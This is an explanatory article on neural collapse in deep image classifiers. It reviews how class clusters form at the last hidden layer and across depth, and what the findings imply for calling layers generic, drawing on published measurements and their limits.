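# Neural collapse and layer specialisation: how image classifiers come to cluster by class, and what that means for comparing layers

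## Layers, class clusters and three meanings of "generic"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "volcano". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which turn the picture into a label through a long series of steps called layers. The layers' settings come from training on labelled examples. Nobody prescribes what the intermediate layers should do, so researchers have to find out by measurement. Two findings have shaped how they think about these layers.

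The older finding is that early layers compute features useful for many visual tasks, such as edges and patches of colour, while late layers specialise in the task the network was trained on. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, gave this claim its best-known test. The newer finding comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), who in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* kept training classifiers that already made no mistakes on their training pictures. In the last hidden layer, pictures of the same class gathered ever more tightly around a single point, and the points for the different classes ended up equally far apart. They called this neural collapse. It is unrelated to model collapse, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe as the decay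 of generative models trained on the output of earlier models.

The two findings seem to fit together. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that classes become progressively better separated with depth. It takes more than this to show that late layers sort pictures by class and so lose whatever other tasks would need, partly because people mean several things when they call a layer "generic".

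### From picture to label

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule such as replacing every negative result with zero. The numbers a layer outputs for one picture are the layer's activations, and together they form an activation vector. A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can speak of the distance between two pictures at a layer, or of a cluster of pictures.

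Papyan and colleagues divide the network into two parts. The layers up to and including the last hidden layer compute a vector h from the image. The final linear classifier then gives each class c a score, w_c · h + b_c, where w_c is that class's list of weights and b_c is a single number for that class. The network labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to map images to vectors that flat boundaries can separate by class.

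Papers name the layers differently. Papyan and colleagues call h the "last-layer" activations, and others call it the penultimate layer. Yosinski and colleagues use "last layer" for the layer that outputs the class scores. "The last layer is specific to its task" can therefore refer to either layer. It is true of the output layer almost by definition, since each output stands for one class.

Three families of network come up often. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across the image. A ResNet is also convolutional, but each of its blocks takes an input x and outputs x + r(x), so the block only has to learn the correction r(x). A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them.

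The datasets are also few:

- MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Training past zero error

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. Its progress is measured by training error and training loss. Training error is the share of training pictures that the network labels wrongly. Training loss also depends on the network's confidence. In its most common form, cross-entropy, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the other classes less. The picture is labelled correctly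 and adds nothing to the error, but its loss is 0.51. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The loss can therefore keep falling after the error reaches zero, and the weights keep changing. This period is the terminal phase of training, in which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse.

Most training recipes also penalise large weights, a practice known as weight decay. The quantity to minimise becomes

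training loss + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖θ‖²),

where W holds the weights of the final classifier, θ holds all the weights before it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a network that already gets every training picture right can lower its loss simply by scaling up its final weights. With it, that route has a cost. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran about 3,900 training runs and concluded that, in training of realistic length, collapse does not emerge without weight decay. The way the training algorithm applies the decay matters too.

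### Reusing a layer and reading a layer

Much of the evidence about layers comes from reusing part of a trained network. An experimenter can copy some of its layers into a new network, add new layers on top, and train on a new task. The copied layers are either frozen, meaning they stay fixed during this training, or fine-tuned, meaning they keep changing along with the new layers.

Whether the network is frozen or fine-tuned for the test can change the result of a comparison. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different training objectives, then tested them on other datasets, including one of car models. With the network frozen and only a new linear classifier trained on top, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached 60.3% on the cars. One trained with cosine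 softmax reached only 36.7%, even though it was slightly better on ImageNet itself. After fine-tuning, both reached 91.3%. Accuracy with frozen layers measures how usable the original features are without further training. Fine-tuned accuracy also depends on what the network can still learn, so it is a much weaker measure of those features.

A linear probe takes less computation. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer, without changing the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a probe after the first block mislabelled 94% of validation pictures, while one after the last block mislabelled 31%.

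Later layers make the class easier for a linear classifier to read, but they cannot add information about the picture, because each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a successful probe does not show whether the network uses what the probe found. They advise comparing a probe with one trained on random labels, because a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising, and they warn against treating low accuracy as proof that the information is missing.

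### Measuring how tightly classes cluster

Neural collapse concerns distances between activations, whereas a probe measures accuracy. To see how researchers measure neural collapse, suppose a layer has a single activation, which is 1 and 3 for two pictures of class A, and 7 and 9 for two pictures of class B.

The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. Every picture lies 1 away from its own class mean, so the within-class variance, the average squared distance, is 1. Each class mean lies 3 away from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is 9. The two add up to the total variance of 10. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1/9, or about 0.11.

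If the points now move to 1.9, 2.1, 7.9 and 8.1, the class means stay the same, so the between-class variance is still 9, but the within-class variance drops to 0.01 and the ratio to 0.0011. A linear classifier would separate the classes perfectly in either case, so accuracy stays the same while the ratio falls. This is why the ratio can keep falling long after training error has reached zero. The ratio also doesn't depend on scale, because multiplying every activation by ten multiplies both variances by 100.

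Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, so covariance matrices replace the two variances, but the idea is the same. Neural collapse consists of four regularities, NC1 to NC4, and the first is that within-class variation shrinks.

Papers do not all use the same ratio. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, divide the average variance of two classes by the squared distance between their means. In the example that distance is 6, so their measure gives 1/36, or 0.028, while the other ratio gave 0.11. The figures also depend on whether the pictures come from the training set or the test set. Papyan and colleagues used training pictures, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 fails to collapse in the same way on test pictures.

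### What "generic" can mean

The most common meaning of "generic" is that a layer's features work for other tasks. Yosinski and colleagues call such features general, as opposed to specific. Features learned on task A are general to the extent that they can be used for task B, so the same layer can be general for one choice of B and specific for another. Testing this requires trying the layer on a new task, as Yosinski and colleagues did by transplanting frozen layers from one network to another.

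How useful an early layer appears depends on the test. The first two layers of their eight-layer network transferred almost perfectly when new layers were trained on top. The first block of Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 was nearly useless to a linear probe, even on the network's own task. The networks differ, but the larger difference is between the tests, because further layers can build on features that a linear probe can't use to classify images accurately.

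"Generic" can also mean that separately trained networks all learn the same thing. *Convergent Learning* (2015) gave this question its name. It compared networks of one architecture that had started from different random weights, and found a shared core of features along with some rare ones that appeared in one network and not in another. The evidence here has to come from at least two networks, and the answer depends on what differs between them:

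- **Dataset.** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found that early layers, but not later ones, are similar when the networks train on different datasets. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores how alike two layers arrange the same pictures.
- **Architecture.** Here the pattern can reverse. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, cites a comparison in which convolutional networks and vision transformers differed in their early layers and converged in later ones.

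It depends just as much on what counts as the same. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) tried to match groups of individual neurons across two networks that differed only in their random start. Most convolutional layers showed very little similarity, though layers near the input matched better. Two layers can arrange pictures in much the same way even if their individual neurons don't match.

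Agreement on a single summary number is even weaker evidence. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) scored how well each layer's input can be recovered. For VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the scores were close in the early and middle layers but differed in the last layer, at 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for CIFAR-100. That fits the idea of shared early layers, but two layers could preserve equal amounts of their input while computing different features from it.

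Finally, people call a layer generic when its activations do not group by class. The ratio of within-class to between-class variation measures this, and computing it requires only one network and one set of labels.

It is easy to shift from one meaning to another, and papers have long done so. Yosinski and colleagues begin by calling first-layer features such as striped edge filters and colour blobs general because they appear in networks trained on all sorts of natural images. About a page later, they formally define generality as usefulness for another task. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers, reasons that if early layers build a general-purpose, shared code, that code should transfer well to unrelated tasks. This is a sensible hypothesis, but the sharing alone would not establish it, and the study goes on to fine-tune networks on nine tasks.

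Two networks can agree closely without having learned anything. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared pairs of untrained vision networks with the same architecture but different random weights, and measured how far they agreed on which pictures are each other's nearest neighbours. The average overlap was 0.83, compared with only 0.19 between trained and untrained networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) likewise found that untrained networks have some structure in common, but that it differs strongly from what trained networks learn. Such agreement is also not much use for a task. When Yosinski and colleagues froze three or more layers of random weights at the bottom of their network, accuracy fell to near chance, though they caution that the network with three random layers failed to converge in training and that other settings might have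 done better. On MNIST, a much easier dataset, Alain and Bengio found that random layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

A layer can also be shared between networks because it is organised by class. If two networks learn the same classes and both collapse completely, their last hidden layers map those classes to the same set of equally spaced points, up to rotation and scale. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (2023) observed something close to this in ResNet-50 networks trained to give pictures of the same class similar representations. A linear map matched one network's representations to another's significantly better once collapse had set in.

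Researchers disagree more about whether a layer organised by class can still be useful for other tasks. Galanti and colleagues argue that it can. They find that when a network has trained on many classes with many pictures each, pictures from new classes also form tight clusters, so a handful of examples is enough to locate each new class and train a classifier for it. Kornblith and colleagues compared training objectives and found that every objective that beat ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet also separated the classes more, but produced frozen features that did worse on most other datasets. Both results can hold, since clusters could be good enough for learning from a few examples and still have lost detail that a looser arrangement would have kept. But a layer's usefulness for new tasks can't be inferred directly from how tightly it clusters the old classes.

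## Measurements of the last hidden layer

The first evidence for neural collapse came from Papyan and colleagues, who trained 480 image classifiers into the terminal phase and recorded how the activations in the last hidden layer changed. Other researchers have since repeated the measurements with different training objectives, unbalanced datasets and pictures not used in training. Activations for training pictures cluster by class under most ordinary training conditions, but the clustering is much weaker for new pictures. Even a cluster that looks like a single point can hold usable detail.

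### The 480 networks

The seven datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs, with few labelled examples). Papyan and colleagues cut MNIST to 5,000 training pictures per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600, so that every class within a dataset had the same number. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted or flipped copies of the training pictures.

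They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on each dataset. A DenseNet is a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. Training minimised cross-entropy with weight decay for 300 epochs (passes through the training pictures) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The result of training depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, so they tried 10 learning rates for each architecture on ImageNet and 25 for each architecture on each of the other six datasets. In total, they trained 30 networks on ImageNet and 450 on the other datasets. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

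They took the terminal phase to start when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. They did not require 100% because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images that can prevent a perfect score.

### The four regularities

Write h for the activation vector of one picture at the last hidden layer, μ_c for the mean of class c, μ_G for the overall mean and C for the number of classes. The within-class and between-class covariance matrices are:

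Σ_W = average over all pictures of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

NC1 is the collapse of within-class variation: Σ_W shrinks towards zero. What matters is its size relative to Σ_B, as the same researchers later made explicit, and the quantity they plotted is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse, because C class means can differ from one another in at most C − 1 directions, while the layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. In the earlier two-class example, where the ratio of the variances was 1/9, the measure is half that, about 0.056. After the points tighten, it is about 0.00056.

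In the plots of Papyan and colleagues, the value began to fall before the terminal phase of training and kept falling well after that phase started. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, with its features appearing before the terminal phase and becoming more exact during it.

Because it uses the pseudoinverse, the measure excludes within-class variation along any direction in which the class means all agree. Its value can therefore approach zero while pictures of the same class still differ along those directions.

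NC2 concerns the arrangement of the class means. Measured from the overall mean, they become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle:

‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0

cosine of the angle between (μ_c − μ_G) and (μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1), for every pair of different classes.

Three plots support this. One shows the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, another shows the standard deviation of the cosines across all pairs of classes, and the third shows how far the cosines lie, on average, from −1/(C − 1). All three quantities decreased during training, both for the class means and for the weight vectors of the final classifier.

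NC3 says that the classifier's weights line up with the class means. If W is the matrix of classifier weights and M the matrix whose columns are the vectors μ_c − μ_G, then

Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The plotted quantity is the square of this distance, and it decreased too. For a network that sorts animals, this means that the weight vector for "frog" ends up pointing in the same direction as the average frog picture, as seen from the overall mean.

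NC4 describes the network's decisions. The class with the highest score becomes the class with the nearest mean:

the c that maximises w_c · h + b_c → the c that minimises ‖h − μ_c‖.

Unlike the other plots, this one uses test images. It shows the share of images for which the network's label differed from the class with the nearest training mean, and that share tended towards zero. The labels can still be wrong, since both methods can give the same incorrect class.

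Papyan and colleagues prove that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best linear classifier for those activations also satisfies NC3 and NC4, so most later measurements focus on NC1 and NC2.

### The angles between classes

The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF: C vectors of equal length, with every pair at the same and largest possible angle. The angle follows from a short calculation. When the classes are equally large, the vectors from the overall mean to the class means add up to zero. Give each of them length 1 and let θ be the angle between any two. The squared length of their sum is then

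C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0,

which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

| Classes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° |
| 10 | −1/9 | about 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −1/999 | about 90.06° |

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean. Ten class means no longer fit in a plane, and the angle between any two, measured from the overall mean, is slightly more than 90 degrees. With 1,000 classes, every pair is almost perpendicular.

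By the same calculation, if the vectors are equally long and add up to zero, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1) however they are arranged. Suppose four classes form two pairs, with the means in each pair coinciding and the two pairs on opposite sides of the overall mean. Two of the six cosines are 1 and four are −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a simplex ETF, although the means do not form one. The plots of spread are therefore more informative about NC2 than an average angle would be, because they show that the individual angles converge. In a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network, the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as it is from the mean for trucks, so the distances between class means no longer reflect which classes look alike.

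### Accuracy after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues also compared test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch. The differences between the two, in percentage points, are:

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
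| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases. The median change was +0.35 points and the mean was +0.50. All three falls were on the datasets with 100 or more classes. On ImageNet, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and the DenseNet's from 65.04% to 62.38%. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 77.19% to 76.56%.

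The researchers describe the table as showing steady improvement, and list better performance on new pictures among the benefits of collapse. The extra training did bring a modest gain on most of the smaller datasets, but on the largest dataset two of the three networks got worse. The table is weaker evidence that collapse caused the gains, since the weights were changing in many ways at once. The comparison also favours late training, because the researchers picked each learning rate by its test error in the last epoch.

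They also measured the smallest change to a picture that makes the network label it differently. Relative to the size of the picture, this minimum grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 during the terminal phase. The mean is much higher than the median because a few networks improved far more than the rest.

### A different loss

All 480 networks were trained to minimise cross-entropy. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, repeated the measurements with squared error, the squared difference between the network's scores and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They used the same three architectures and the five datasets with ten classes. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where earlier work had found that squared error needs an extra rescaling to perform well.

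All four regularities appeared again, and within-class variation tended to shrink faster than under cross-entropy. The exceptions were the ResNet and the DenseNet on STL-10, which sometimes converged more slowly or followed a different trend. Han and colleagues suspect the cause is the larger images, which make optimisation harder, but they did not test this. After training error reached zero, accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, with a median gain of 0.96 points across all 15. It fell only for the DenseNet on SVHN, from 95.61% to 95.23%.

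Squared error is easier to analyse, and the researchers could split the loss into parts that correspond to the regularities. The part that depends on the arrangement of the class means and classifier shrank fastest. After that, most of the remaining loss came from within-class variation. So the classes spread out early in training, and the clusters tightened afterwards.

### Weight decay, batch normalisation and many classes

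Besides their choice of architectures, these experiments had weight decay and batch normalisation in common. Batch normalisation recentres and rescales each activation using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training pictures. Han and colleagues ask how much each of the two contributes to collapse. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that collapse depends on weight decay.

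Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, varied both factors together. They measured collapse by the cosine between two pictures' activation vectors. At full collapse, the cosine is 1 if the pictures belong to the same class and −1/(C − 1) if they belong to different classes, where C is the number of classes. They reported the worst class and the worst pair of classes as well as the average, because an average can hide a few classes that have not collapsed.

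The simplest tests used artificial data with four classes and 8,000 training examples, and small fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. With batch normalisation, collapse grew smoothly stronger as weight decay increased, as long as the network could still fit all its training data. Without batch normalisation, stronger weight decay had an unstable effect or weakened collapse. During training, collapse increased as the loss fell in networks with batch normalisation, but in the other networks it changed little after the first few epochs, even though the loss kept falling.

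Batch normalisation also strengthened collapse in most cases for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the result was less clear-cut. The scale of the activations also seems to matter. When Pan and Cao fixed the scale that batch normalisation gives the last hidden layer, smaller values mostly led to stronger collapse on the artificial data. The exception was a six-layer network that fitted its data so well that it collapsed almost perfectly at every scale.

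Pan and Cao's results with 1,000 classes are more mixed. They trained networks with batch normalisation on 100,000 pictures from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A ResNet collapsed most clearly, and more so with stronger weight decay. In the VGG networks, stronger weight decay pulled pictures of the same class together, as expected, but it also pulled different classes towards one another, the opposite of what their theory predicts. They conclude that the way training proceeds, which their theory leaves out, matters more as the number of classes grows. Collapse is still possible with many classes, since the networks of Papyan and colleagues did approach equal angles on ImageNet. But the VGG results show that classes can form tighter clusters without becoming evenly spaced, so a good NC1 value does not guarantee NC2.

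Neural collapse also requires the network's nonlinear steps. *Flat oceans* (2026) followed small networks trained on MNIST with three common nonlinear rules, and compared them with a control that had none. The control showed no comparable concentration of pictures around their class means. The authors caution that these measurements do not establish every property of collapse in every architecture.

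### Unbalanced classes

The classes in the benchmark datasets are equal or nearly equal in size, but those in many real datasets are not. In the Places2 collection of scene photographs, the largest classes have about eight times as many pictures as the smallest. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied how unequal class sizes affect the even spacing in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*.

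The researchers used a simplified mathematical model of the last hidden layer and the classifier, with some large classes and some small ones. The imbalance ratio R is the number of training examples in a large class divided by the number in a small class. As R increases, the model predicts that the classifier's weight vectors for the small classes move closer together. At some finite value of R they become identical, which the researchers call minority collapse. The network then gives every small class the same probability, whatever the picture. This threshold is lower when the model limits the weights and activations to smaller sizes, roughly as stronger weight decay does in a real network.

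Fang and colleagues then trained VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using a training setup close to Papyan and colleagues'. They kept three, five or seven of the ten classes at full size and cut down the others. Once R was large enough, the angles between the small classes' weight vectors shrank to zero. For one VGG network on CIFAR-10, this happened close to the value of R that the model predicted.

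In a further test, the small classes stayed at five or six pictures each and only the large classes gained pictures. Accuracy on the small classes got worse when R reached 1,000, even though they had lost no training data. The large classes dominated the loss, and the easiest way to reduce it further was to spread their weight vectors apart, which left those of the small classes closer together.

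Minority collapse breaks some of the conditions of neural collapse. A network that cannot tell the small classes apart never reaches zero training error, so it never enters the terminal phase. The equal angles of NC2 are also lost, and even below the threshold the small classes are closer together than the large ones. NC1 is more robust, since the model predicts that images still cluster around their class means under mild conditions. A study of layers in a network trained on unbalanced data therefore can't assume that the class means are arranged symmetrically, even if within-class variation is small.

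### Training pictures and test pictures

Almost all these measurements use the pictures on which the network trained. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse is mainly a fact about how training fits those pictures, and says little about how the network treats new ones. Part of their case is that researchers had not made clear what collapse on new pictures would mean, so they define it in two ways:

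- Under strong test collapse, every new picture lands on the point belonging to its correct class, or more exactly the class that the best possible classifier would choose.
- Under weak test collapse, every new picture lands on one of the C points, but it may be the wrong one.

Both definitions describe the limit of endless training and must hold for training sets of any size. The strong version is unrealistic because even a network trained on only ten pictures would have to classify new pictures as well as the best possible classifier. The weak version is possible in principle. One could add layers to a finished network that replace its activations with a code for the chosen class, so that every picture lands on one of C points. But Hui and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network.

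They tested this with ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, training each network until it made no errors and its training loss was close to zero. They then divided the average squared distance of pictures from their class mean by the average squared distance of class means from the overall mean. On test pictures, this ratio stayed well above its value on training pictures and did not become negligible in any setting. Even on training pictures, it did not always get close to zero, for example in VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. This may be partly due to the measure, which includes within-class variation in every direction, while the trace formula includes it only in directions where the class means differ. The networks and training schedules also differed.

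Clustering of training pictures and clustering of test pictures can change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training pictures from 12,500 to 50,000, a ResNet18 clustered test pictures more tightly and training pictures more loosely. They note that training had to stop at some point, and they expect that endless training would make the variation among training pictures vanish for every size of training set. They also warn against concluding that tighter test clusters cause the better accuracy seen with larger training sets. A network that makes fewer mistakes on new pictures has to scatter them less, whatever the cause of the improvement.

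By contrast, Han and colleagues report that in networks trained with either loss, test pictures still visibly collapsed in several combinations of dataset and architecture, though much more slowly than training pictures. At the end of training, test pictures varied more than training pictures, and this variation was generally larger for harder datasets. In an interview for AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), they again said that collapse is much slower on test data.

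The disagreement is mostly about the definition of collapse. Han and colleagues call it collapse when the variation shrinks as training continues, while Hui and colleagues require it to vanish. Galanti and colleagues had reported clustering on new pictures and new classes, but Hui and colleagues set that result aside because it did not show variation vanishing for a training set of fixed size. Both groups found much looser clusters on test pictures than on training pictures, so a similarity score that compares layers on test pictures will involve looser clusters than the original plots suggest.

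Collapse on the training set can't show that a network has learned anything that applies to new pictures. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier experiments that found collapse in networks trained on random labels, which contain no pattern that could carry over to new pictures.

Collapse is also not necessary for good accuracy. Hui and colleagues point to networks that see each training example at most once, as is common when the training data come from huge internet collections. These networks do not fit their training set closely enough to collapse on it, yet they can perform as well on new data as networks that do. However, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that training a three-layer network can achieve both NC1 and a test loss that approaches zero when the classes in the data are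 well separated.

### What remains inside a collapsed class

If all pictures of a class ended up at one point, the last hidden layer would contain no information about a picture except its class. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and training a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, which did not distinguish the two classes in a pair.

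The last hidden layer collapsed by the usual measures. NC1 and NC2, computed for the five merged classes, fell as they had in earlier studies. But the distances between individual pictures still depended on their original classes. Even after the training error had reached zero, two airplanes were closer together on average than an airplane and a dog. At one stage in training the activations formed ten clusters, matching the original classes, and these later drew together into five. The finer structure within the five clusters remained after 1,000 epochs.

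To find out how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues tried to recover it from the activations alone:

1. They took the activations of each merged class and flattened them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. They split each merged class into two groups with a standard clustering method, which gave ten groups in all.
3. They used the ten groups as labels for a linear probe on the original activations.
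4. They tested the probe on the CIFAR-10 test set, trying each way of matching the groups to the ten original classes and reporting the best.

The probe reached over 93% accuracy, about as high as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If collapse had been complete, the probe would have had only five points to tell apart, so it could have given only five different answers and been right on at most half of a test set with ten equally large classes. The procedure used one outside fact, that each merged class contained two original ones, but the network had still separated the original classes without labels for them.

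Suppose the class with mean 2 in the two-class example contains two kinds of picture, one always at 1.9 and the other always at 2.1. The other class lies around 8. The gap of 0.2 is tiny next to the distance of 6 between the classes, so it hardly affects the NC1 measure. A linear probe can still separate the two kinds perfectly by placing a boundary at 2.0. In a layer with many activations, the difference may also lie along a direction that the trace formula ignores. A low NC1 value therefore shows only that within-class differences are small by that measure, not that they carry no information.

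Splitting classes had a similar effect to merging them. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters, matching the number of original classes, and traces of that grouping were still visible at the end.

More detail survives when the classes merged under one label look less alike. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups of related things. A ResNet-18 trained on these 20 labels mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though it kept buses, pickup trucks and trains apart from the bicycles and motorcycles. When the 100 classes were grouped at random instead, the original classes stayed much better separated. The strongest result, on CIFAR-10, therefore comes from an especially favourable case, because classes such as airplane and dog look very different.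 Real labels more often group similar things, and the network may then lose the distinction between them.

On the merged CIFAR-10 classes, the finer structure appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and some combinations of learning rate and weight decay preserved it better than others. Two networks with equally tight clusters can therefore differ in what their last hidden layers retain about an image, and the collapse measures alone won't show the difference.

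## Measurements from the first layer to the last

Neural collapse describes a single layer near the end of the network. To find out whether the classes separate gradually across the layers or abruptly in the last few, researchers measure every layer of the same network, using the labels it was trained on. They generally find that the classes separate gradually with depth, but they disagree about which layers increase the separation most. Much of that disagreement comes from the choice of scale for measuring separation.

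### Linear probes at every layer

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for this purpose, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In their ResNet-50, probe error on ImageNet validation pictures fell almost without interruption:

| Position of the probe | Error |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| After block 4 | 87% |
| After block 8 | 77% |
| After block 12 | 57% |
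| After block 16 | 31% |

Only the eighth of the 16 blocks raised the error, by one percentage point. The first eight blocks together lowered it by 22 points and the last eight by 46. Inception v3, another convolutional network, showed the same steady improvement.

The comparison somewhat favours late layers. Each channel of a convolutional layer holds one filter's output at every position in the picture. To keep the ResNet-50 probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number, so the probe after the first block received 256 numbers and the one after the last block received 2,048. The reduction also discards where in the picture a feature occurs, which may matter more in early layers.

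The training loss depends only on the network's final output, so any separation in the intermediate layers is a by-product and does not always appear. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for MNIST with a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that the first half contributed nothing useful.

### A constant rate per layer

A probe's error can't show how tight the clusters are once the classes are fully separated. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured the clusters themselves at every layer, using

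D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

When the classes are equally large, this is the NC1 measure without the division by the number of classes. Let D_0 be its value for the raw pixels and D_l its value after l layers. He and Su found that, late in training,

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0, with ρ between 0 and 1.

Each layer multiplies D by the same factor ρ, so the logarithm of D falls along a straight line. If D_0 is 50 and ρ is 0.5, D is about 0.2 after eight layers. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every three and a half layers.

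The main experiments used fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on FashionMNIST with each of three algorithms. In all nine cases, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.

Correlation is a lenient test of a straight line. The logarithm of D could fall faster and faster over seven layers, with the last layer lowering it 13 times as much as the first, and the correlation could still be −0.96. Values between −0.997 and −1 are much stronger evidence, but He and Su also chose conditions that favoured the law. For each network they tried five or seven learning rates and kept the one whose results fitted the law best. By default they trained on only 1,000 pictures, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The pattern also appeared with 5,000 pictures and at 32 by 32 pixels, so it does not depend on the tiny dataset, but networks trained under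 less favourable settings may fit the law less closely.

The straight line takes time to form. Before training, D may rise from one layer to the next. The early layers start to reduce it first, and the later ones then come to reduce it as much. In a 20-layer network, the line was clear by epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, but D at the last hidden layer did not settle until after epoch 400. The reduction in D therefore becomes even across layers well before collapse at the last hidden layer is complete.

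The law also held approximately in VGG networks and in AlexNet, an older convolutional network. In small ResNets and in a DenseNet it held when He and Su counted each block, rather than each layer, as one step. In other settings it was weaker or absent:

- **No batch normalisation.** The networks were hard to train, and even those that trained well often did not follow the law clearly.
- **ResNet18.** The pattern was less pronounced than in shallower ResNets.
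- **Training in two stages.** When they trained the first ten layers of a 20-layer network with the rest frozen, and then the reverse, the correlation was −0.971. They count this as a failure of the law. Test accuracy on a reduced CIFAR-10 was 19.67%, against 23.85% for ordinary training, although both networks fitted their training pictures perfectly.
- **Language.** BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to tell positive sentences from negative ones, did not follow the law.
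- **New pictures.** On test pictures the law held only roughly.

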